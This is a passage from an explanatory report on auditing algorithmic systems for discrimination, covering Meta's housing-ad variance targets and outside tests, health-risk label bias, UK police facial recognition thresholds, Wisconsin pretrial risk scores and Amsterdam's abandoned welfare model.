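All three results can be true. The external audit supported the company's account of how it trained its models, which is useful evidence of effort. But a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and still produce a gap among the people who later apply. Seven models were also too few to show what would happen across hundreds of positions. If 10.6% of positions had a problem, a random sample of seven would miss all of them nearly half the time.

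The company funded the external audit, which gives readers a reason to ask who chose the models and questions, though it does not make the findings false. The 2026 study was better protected from company influence because its agreement barred pymetrics from changing or blocking the findings. The company could review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential information. If the findings were negative, it could also start fixing the problem and have its efforts described in the publication.

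Under that agreement, the researchers could not share the data and had to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end, which makes it hard for anyone else to check the results. They also worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from volunteering data. They recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms. Without such a requirement, vendors that cooperate may face more criticism than those that refuse.

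### Disparate impact in US employment law

The legal consequences of a low impact ratio have become less certain. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, cannot repeal that provision, but it directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

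*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memorandum went further in June 2026, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII. The Justice Department issued its opinion against the employee selection guidelines the same month. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 in New York is therefore less likely than before to face a federal investigation. But rejected applicants can still bring their own cases, and state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

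Applicants are also testing whether they can sue software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

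Mills describes the case as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. A second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether hiring scores fall under the federal law on consumer reports, which would require disclosures. If vendors become liable for their customers' results, they will have a stronger reason to check each position, and they are better able to do so than most employers. A New York bias audit would help little with Mobley's age claim because the city does not require auditors to compare applicants by age.

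## Meta's housing advertisements: a compliance target tested from outside

New York City makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no limit on them. The US government went further in its 2022 settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over who saw housing ads. The settlement led to numerical targets, regular reports, an outside reviewer and court oversight. The reviewer repeatedly found that Meta had met the targets. Independent researchers then bought ads to test the system Meta used to meet them, and found that it made audiences more balanced by race but that fewer people saw the ads.

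### The settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, such as adults in a particular city. Meta's software then selects which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. An ad that is open to everybody can therefore go mostly to one group, even if the advertiser did not want this.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time. It also agreed to three changes for housing ads:

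- It would stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.
- It would offer advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics.
- It would build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce disparities in who sees the ads.

The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's value depended largely on whether the new system worked. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the system, and Meta launched it for housing ads. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), by Meta's vice president of civil rights, reports that Meta had voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit ads by October.

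### How the target works

The target concerns *impressions*, the individual times an ad appears to someone, so a person who sees an ad five times accounts for five. For each housing ad, Meta compares a group's share of the impressions with that group's share of the *eligible audience*, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.

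The settlement uses "variance" to mean the gap between the two sets of shares, which differs from the word's usual meaning in statistics:

**Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|**

The sum covers every group, so if men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postal areas.

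The baseline gives more weight to people who have recently seen more ads. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, describes the weights as impressions of housing ads in the March edition of its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as impressions of all ads. The difference could matter if ad delivery was already biased. Suppose women received only 40% of housing ad impressions last month because of a biased algorithm. Weighting by housing ads would set their eligible share at 40%, so a new ad that gave women 40% of its impressions would have a variance of zero.

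The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance is within a given limit, either 10% or 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. By the end of the year, 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to be within the 10% limit for sex, and 81.0% for estimated race. For the 5% limit, the targets were 84.5% for sex and 61.0% for estimated race.

These limits are looser than they may appear. The ad in the example above is exactly at the 10% limit, yet men receive only two-thirds as many impressions as women. A hiring tool that selected men at two-thirds the rate of women would fail the four-fifths rule.

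The limit could allow an ad to exclude a small group completely. Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on an artificial audience in which 9.97% of users were African American, about 65% were white, 18% were Hispanic and 7% were from other groups. If an ad eligible to be shown to this audience never appeared to an African American user, and its impressions went to the other groups in proportion, its variance would be 9.97%. It would meet the 10% threshold and fail the 5% threshold, but Meta could let 39% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions fail the 5% threshold for race.

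### How the system adjusts bids

Meta decides which ad a person sees through an automatic auction. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's value in the auction:

**Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is the probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf. The VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning.

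Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $2.00 and a quality score of 0.010, and must beat a rival ad valued at 0.055. Meta's model estimates that a woman has a 3% chance of clicking and a man has a 2% chance. The housing ad is worth 2.00 × 0.03 + 0.010 = 0.070 for her, so it wins. It is worth 0.050 for him, so it loses. If the VRS finds that too few impressions are going to men, it might multiply the bid for him by 1.25, raising the total to 0.060, enough to win. It could also multiply the bid for her by 0.7, lowering the total to 0.052, so she no longer sees the ad.

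The system does not receive each person's race or sex. A machine learning model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the ad's variance to predict whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the gap. Meta does not tell advertisers about these adjustments or their cost.

Raising a bid can bring the ad to someone who would have missed it, though perhaps at a higher price, while lowering a bid keeps the ad from someone who would have seen it. Both adjustments reduce variance, so they count equally toward the target.

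### What the reviewer checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays for the work. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a table of housing ads that had received at least 300 impressions. For each ad, the table listed the eligible and actual impressions for each group and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and compared coverage with the targets.

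Guidehouse's first *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* report (2023) covered January to April 2023. The March 2024 report covered September to December 2023, and the October 2024 report covered May to August 2024. The table shows coverage for ads with at least 300 impressions.

| | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
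|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in all three periods, and coverage for race improved each time. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, as expected if both organisations applied the same formula to the same table. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but is weaker evidence that the impression data in the table were accurate.

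Guidehouse had no records of individual users from the reporting periods, so it tested the earlier steps with an invented dataset of one million users and 1,000 housing ads. It had Meta process the dataset and compared the output with its own calculations. It found that Meta's method for estimating race closely matched its own. But a test on invented data could not show whether Meta had recorded real impressions correctly. Guidehouse also received no information about costs, and its table gave the number of impressions but not the number of people who saw each ad.

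The review exposed a fault in Meta's sampling. Meta estimates each ad's eligible audience from a sample of users, normally 6,000. While investigating Guidehouse's results, Meta discovered that its software had sometimes returned much smaller samples without raising an alert. In late 2023, about 10% of samples had fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated that the fault could have inflated coverage by at most 0.13 percentage points, assuming every ad with a very small sample had failed. Meta's narrowest margin over a target was 1.2 points.

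The method of estimating race made a larger difference. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse raised this cut-off to 60% on its invented data, coverage for race among ads with more than 1,000 impressions rose from 77.9% to 79.0% at the 10% threshold and from 53.1% to 55.6% at the 5% threshold. These increases of 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points are about as large as the margins by which Meta met its real targets for such ads in late 2023 (1.3 and 2.4 points).

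Meta chose the less favorable of the two cut-offs, and Guidehouse accepted 50% as standard practice. Still, the choice of cut-off could have decided whether a company passed or failed. Neither cut-off shows how many users Meta placed in the wrong group.

Meta also adds random noise to its racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. The noise makes the result for a single ad unreliable. When Meta processed the same invented data 30 times for the March 2024 report, one ad's variance ranged from 1.6% to 10.8%. On average, the noise raised variance, which made compliance slightly harder. It also makes outside checks harder, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to noise.

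### An experiment with 36 pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system without any help from Meta. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS, and once without the label. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those. They chose six ads for other things:

- a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women
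- golf, which they expected Meta to show mostly to white men
- two universities whose ads had shown signs of biased delivery in earlier research
- an insurance product and a financial product

For each audience, the researchers uploaded the details of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, so they could tell a viewer's race from the region Meta reported.

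They tested race and sex separately and repeated each test on three audiences. Six ads, two characteristics and three audiences gave 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

The VRS reduced racial variance. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the VRS brought variance below 5%. This supports Guidehouse's conclusion with evidence from outside Meta's reports.

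The results for sex were less impressive, because there was less variance to correct. Without the system, variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs (83%), close to the settlement's target of 84.5% for ads of this size. These test ads do not represent housing ads in general, but the comparison suggests that Meta might have come close to some of its targets for sex without the system. Guidehouse's coverage figures can't be used to check this, because they all come from after the system's launch.

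### Fewer people saw the ads

Imana and colleagues also measured *reach*, the number of different people who see an ad. Across the 36 pairs, switching on the VRS reduced reach by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because each ad had a fixed budget. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%.

The researchers then looked more closely at the six pairs for the hair product. Without the VRS, Meta showed this ad disproportionately to Black users and women, so a successful correction might have shown it to more white users and men. In four of the six pairs, the VRS instead reduced the ad's reach in both groups being compared. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. This is levelling down in a live advertising system, although the evidence comes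 from one product, and three of the four cases in which both groups lost reach compared men and women.

Simulations by Baumann and colleagues (2024), which Imana and colleagues cite, had already suggested that fairness rules for ad delivery can level down unless the total number of impressions is not allowed to fall.

The voluntary extension to job and credit ads had a much smaller effect. The researchers ran the hair product ad with employment and credit labels on the same three audiences. Black users received 55–60% of the impressions, compared with 60–65% without a label and 43–44% with the housing label. Variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads in every case.

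One unusual ad is weak evidence about employment and credit ads in general, and Meta had not promised to meet the housing targets for them. But an advertiser or regulator who heard that Meta had extended the system to these ads could easily have assumed that it worked as well for them as for housing. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta publish its targets for employment and credit ads so that outsiders can judge whether it meets them.

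### Gaps in the target

The drop in reach did not breach the settlement, because the target counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal impressions. If the eligible audience is evenly split, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men saw the ad. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so a target based on reach should be feasible.

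Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The race target for larger ads allows 19% of them to exceed the 10% threshold, and Meta can choose which ones. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. A company could therefore meet the target while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions uncorrected, compared with about 19% if the exceptions were random.

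This calculation shows what the target permits, but there is no evidence that Meta did it. Guidehouse's figures slightly suggest the opposite. In late 2023, racial coverage at the 10% threshold was 82.3% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, compared with 81.3% for all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,001 impressions is still small, so very large ads could have done much worse without affecting these figures. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes. They also recommend checking whether the ads that miss the threshold tend to be the largest, which Guidehouse could have done with the table it already had.

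The target also has no minimum number of impressions. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad receives 400 impressions from men and 600 from women. Meta could reduce the variance from 10% to zero by cutting women's impressions to 400 without increasing men's. A rule that total impressions must not fall would prevent this.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the experiment, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system covers only race and sex and does not check combinations of the two. Ebadolahi also argues that the goal should not depend on how Meta delivered ads in the past.

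### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested whether fairer delivery has to cost more by comparing the VRS with a simple alternative. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. They made 36 such comparisons with the same six products.

In the vast majority of cases, the split budget reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men, at a lower cost per person. At least for these ads, the lower reach under the VRS therefore resulted from Meta's design, and fairness did not require it. In the terms used for credit models, the researchers had found a promising less discriminatory alternative without access to Meta's software.

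The alternative, budget-splitting, would be harder to use in practice. Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting by race. Meta would have to split the budget itself, sorting individual users by its own estimates of their race, which the VRS was designed to avoid. The number of campaigns would also grow quickly if Meta added age or disability. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. Imana and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems and offer budget-splitting as evidence that Meta could do better, not as a finished solution.

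### How far to trust the experiment

The main weakness is that none of the ads was for housing. The researchers chose several of them because they expected biased delivery, so the VRS probably had more to correct than it would with an ad for an ordinary flat. If larger corrections reduce reach more, the typical loss of reach is smaller than the experiment found. The campaigns were also small and lasted a day, and the VRS took a few hours to begin working. A month-long campaign with a large budget might give different results in either direction.

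The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that used the VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because the ads' audiences will tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate is probably close to correct, because it is similar to a separate measure. Meta could match more of the white voters than of the Black voters to Facebook accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white. The findings on reach and cost do not depend on the baseline estimate.

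Each pair used two different audiences to stop the two versions of an ad from competing with each other. One version may therefore have faced tougher competition from other advertisers. This makes any single pair unreliable, including the six for the hair product, but it should matter less for the average of 36 pairs. The housing label might also change something besides the VRS, and an outsider could not detect that. The researchers have since corrected an error in their published figures for men and say the error does not affect their conclusions.

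Austin's account of the system is from 2023, so it does not respond to the experiment. Austin describes the aim as making the audience that sees an ad more closely reflect the audience eligible to see it, and says that approaches to fairness in digital advertising are still evolving. Meta has a good defence on that aim, since the system reduced racial variance in the experiment and Guidehouse confirmed that coverage met the agreed targets. The Justice Department also shares responsibility for what the target left out, because it agreed to count impressions and to count every ad equally.

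### After June 2026

The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta had agreed to meet the coverage targets only until then, so unless the parties extended the settlement, it no longer requires Meta to keep the system running. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but federal agencies now give disparate-impact cases low priority.

Public reporting had become sparse before the deadline. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the most recent covering the period up to August 2024. Outsiders can check whether the VRS still works without another official report, because Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser. They ran 36 pairs of ads and budgeted $20 per ad, or $1,440 in total.

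## What happened to people when deployed systems were measured and changed

Imana and colleagues could measure who saw an ad on Facebook, but not who then rented a flat or got a job. None of the papers that Rismani and colleagues reviewed had traced a measurement to a harm either. Six well-known cases do so at least partly. They concern hospital care, commercial face analysis, police searches, welfare fraud, holiday bookings and bail. Only the bail study assigned cases at random, so the causes of any change are harder to identify in the others.

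### Label bias in a health-risk score

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a US health model that used patients' costs as a proxy for their need for extra care. Researchers call this problem *label bias*, a flaw in the outcome (the "label") that a model learns to predict.

A simplified example shows why this bias is easy to miss. Suppose white patients generate $1 in medical bills for every $1 of care they need, and Black patients generate 75 cents because they have less access to care. A programme admits everyone whose predicted bills are at least $12,000. A white patient qualifies by needing $12,000 of care, but a Black patient must need $16,000. If the model predicts bills perfectly for both groups, its error rates are zero and its scores are calibrated. An auditor would find the bias only by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

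The real model behaved similarly. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the model was biased against Black patients even though it predicted costs equally well for both races. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach, by contrast, treat the case as a failure of construct validity. They disagree about which concept the auditor is trying to measure, because cost is a good measure of use but a poor measure of need. An auditor therefore has to establish what a score is for before testing it.

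Checking a label for bias need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tested on 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They compared three possible labels (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) and report that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased one. But the method can only choose among labels that someone has recorded. The number of chronic conditions is a better label than costs, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs.

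*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label it is trained to predict is biased. For example, the generosity of a patient's insurance may help predict medical bills but reveal little about illness. Adding it can improve the model's accuracy at predicting bills while making it worse at finding the sickest people.

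Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. The paper also notes that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that their findings might not apply elsewhere.

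The 46.5% figure describes who would have qualified and does not show that anyone received more care. Patients would receive more care only if a hospital adopted the new score, doctors acted on it and patients accepted the help. Even then, the hospital would have no standard way to demonstrate the result. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed health models produce biased results or worsen disparities.

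### Face analysis after a public audit

In 2018, researchers publicly named three companies (IBM, Microsoft and Face++) whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in photographs. Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) tested the companies' updated software on the same photographs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the 2018 audit had not covered, and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

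This is good but not conclusive evidence that public criticism can improve a metric. The researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies might have been improving as well. The three named companies also knew which photographs they would be tested on, and could have improved more on those than on others. The study did not examine how the errors affected people, which would depend on who was using the software and for what.

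Police want software that recognises who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their gender. Axios' *Law enforcement's rising problem* (2019) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found high error rates when software compared two photographs of Asian, African American, Native American or Pacific Islander people. Some products have since improved. The vendor Cognitec's software makes the most errors on West African women aged 65 and over. The rate at which it wrongly matched two different women in this group fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 version, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

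An improved algorithm doesn't help people whose police force still uses the old version. Biometric Update reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it while they used it. A developer can therefore accurately report that its error gap has shrunk even though the gap hasn't changed for some of its customers in over a decade.

### UK police searches: the test

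British police also use Cognitec software to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each possible match a similarity score and can leave out matches that score below a chosen threshold.

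The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. They searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. They measured two rates:

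- The *hit rate* is how often the software finds the right person when that person's photograph is in the database.
- The *false positive rate* is how often it returns somebody when the right person is not there.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
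| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was about 100 times as high for Black women as for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women was only 0.1%, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) just as large, but the gap between the two rates is much too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.75, the rate for white women rose to 3.2%, and the rate for Black women was still 12 times as high, at 38.5%.

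Splitting the results by both race and sex showed that, at a threshold of 0.80, the high false positive rate for Black people came almost entirely from women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%. At 0.90 there were no false positives for anyone, but the software was less likely to find Black people who were in the database (87%) than white people (91%) or Asian people (98%). An auditor who looked at only one threshold could have called the system fair or severely biased, depending on which one.

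The NPL points out that these errors affect people whose photographs the police already hold and who look similar to the unknown person in the picture, rather than that person. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person the police are looking for, so whom the police search for also matters. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When the NPL reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, their share fell to 9%, but the arrest figures it used imply that Black women made up only 1% of those arrested. White people made up 82% of arrests but 43% of false candidates.

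### UK police searches: the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to the council's own documents. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

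The higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500, out of 25,000 searches a month. Whether this was a serious loss depends on how many of the other 10,500 had found the right person. In the NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lowered the hit rate by only eight percentage points, which suggests that most of the lost leads were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and a blurred image from a security camera may produce a low score even for the right person. The police could settle the question by publishing how many leads were correct at each threshold.

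The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the NPL's test, the hit rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups were large.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The policing minister said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), that the Home Office had commissioned the test as the system's provider so that police forces, as its users, could check that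 they were meeting their legal duty on equality. After receiving the results, the forces chose the setting with more bias.

### From a match to an arrest

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not software, decide whom to arrest. A trained operator checks each match, an investigating officer checks it again, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. If both checks work, even a large gap in false positives could result in no wrongful arrests. The NPL could not assess this defence because its test excluded human review.

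The police chiefs' documents state that, as of November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. The Guardian covered its findings, which Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises:

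- Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead and not evidence.
- Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a match.
- In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.
- Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces in them.

These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, but they don't show how many people were harmed. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In December 2025, the Home Office had announced that it had bought a replacement, made by Idemia, which police could use at settings with no significant differences between groups. The purchase is a sign of effort, but it protects people only once police use the replacement at those settings.

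Equal error rates would not remove every source of bias. Police in South Wales can photograph someone with a smartphone and search for the face on the spot. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that an earlier NPL test found no demographic variation in this kind of search. But officers choose whom to scan, and testing the software could not have revealed the disparity in who was scanned. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's scan figures through a freedom of information request. Of the 271 people scanned, about 65 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 30 if scans had followed the pattern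 of arrests.

Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In November 2026, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Some critics, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, consider the technology too dangerous whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, 2025).

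### Risk scores and judges in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that measured how risk scores affect defendants when a judge makes the final decision. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses nine facts about the defendant, including age and previous convictions, but not race or gender. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

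A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the assessment. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the two sets of cases should have differed only by chance. Any later difference beyond chance would then be the effect of giving the judge the assessment.

Imai and colleagues found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, and little effect on existing racial differences in decisions. They found only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high risk scores.

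The effect was small partly because judges already disagreed with many of the recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses the same trial. When judges could not see the assessment, they released about 75% of defendants on a signature bond, a promise to return to court with no money paid up front. In 20.7% of all cases with a hidden assessment, they did so even though it recommended cash bail. When judges and the assessment disagreed, the assessment tended to be harsher. The paper also found that seeing the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate.

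Because judges don't follow every recommendation, an auditor who examines only a tool's recommendations may criticise a tool that leads to equal rates of cash bail and approve one that leads to unequal rates. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and judges never impose it otherwise. If they follow the recommendation 60% of the time for group A and 90% of the time for group B, 18% of each group must pay, and the ten-point gap in recommendations disappears. If the tool instead recommends cash bail for 25% of both groups, and judges follow it 80% of the time for group A and 60% for group B, then 20% of group A and 15% of group B must pay.

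Even the judge's decision does not determine whether a defendant stays in jail. A defendant given cash bail may pay it and go home. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a newer trial of the same assessment in Utah. In its results, "release" means only the judge's decision, because a defendant may stay in jail on other charges. The paper develops a way to compare judges alone, judges with the assessment, and the assessment alone.

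No defendants in the Wisconsin trial had their bail decided by the assessment alone, so it is hard to know how well it would have done without a judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that Imai and colleagues' analysis covers only one judge, and uses data from the trial to simulate how an experiment's design can change the effect it measures. A judge who sees scores in half of the cases may learn from them and apply the lessons to the other half. Decisions in the two halves would then look similar even if the scores had changed how the judge decides.

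Judges in Dane County often departed from the tool's advice, while some British investigators trusted theirs too much. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) expects over-reliance among US government staff who look for fraud, but offers no data. Because reliance varies this much, an organisation that cites human review as a safeguard should record how often its staff reject the system's advice, overall and for each group.

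### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or error. The city's Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the model's code and documents, the city disclosed everything at once, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

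Tests of Smart Check revealed bias, and the city revised the model. It then ran a pilot on real applications. Some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot, and the city scrapped the system, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city found the system neither fair nor effective, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The register lists September 2023 as the end date.

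An adjustment can fail in this way when the people a model is used on differ from those in its training data, as with the hiring tool whose gap appeared only at one employer. Fraud detection is especially prone to this because a city usually knows whether someone committed fraud only if it has investigated them, and past investigators chose people who seemed suspicious rather than a random sample. A model that treats groups equally among the people investigated may therefore still treat them unequally among everyone who applies.

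Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can only really be determined after it has happened. If so, a small pilot is valuable because it limits how many people are discriminated against. Amsterdam's assessments and adjustments did not make its model fair, but the pilot gave the city a reason to stop before the model affected every applicant.

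The pilot provides less evidence about harm. An investigation can be stressful or delay a payment, but a list of flagged applications does not show how much anyone suffered. Abandoning the model also did not guarantee fairer treatment, because staff still had to decide whom to investigate. Knowing whether applicants were better off would require measuring the staff's choices in the same way.

### Airbnb's bookings

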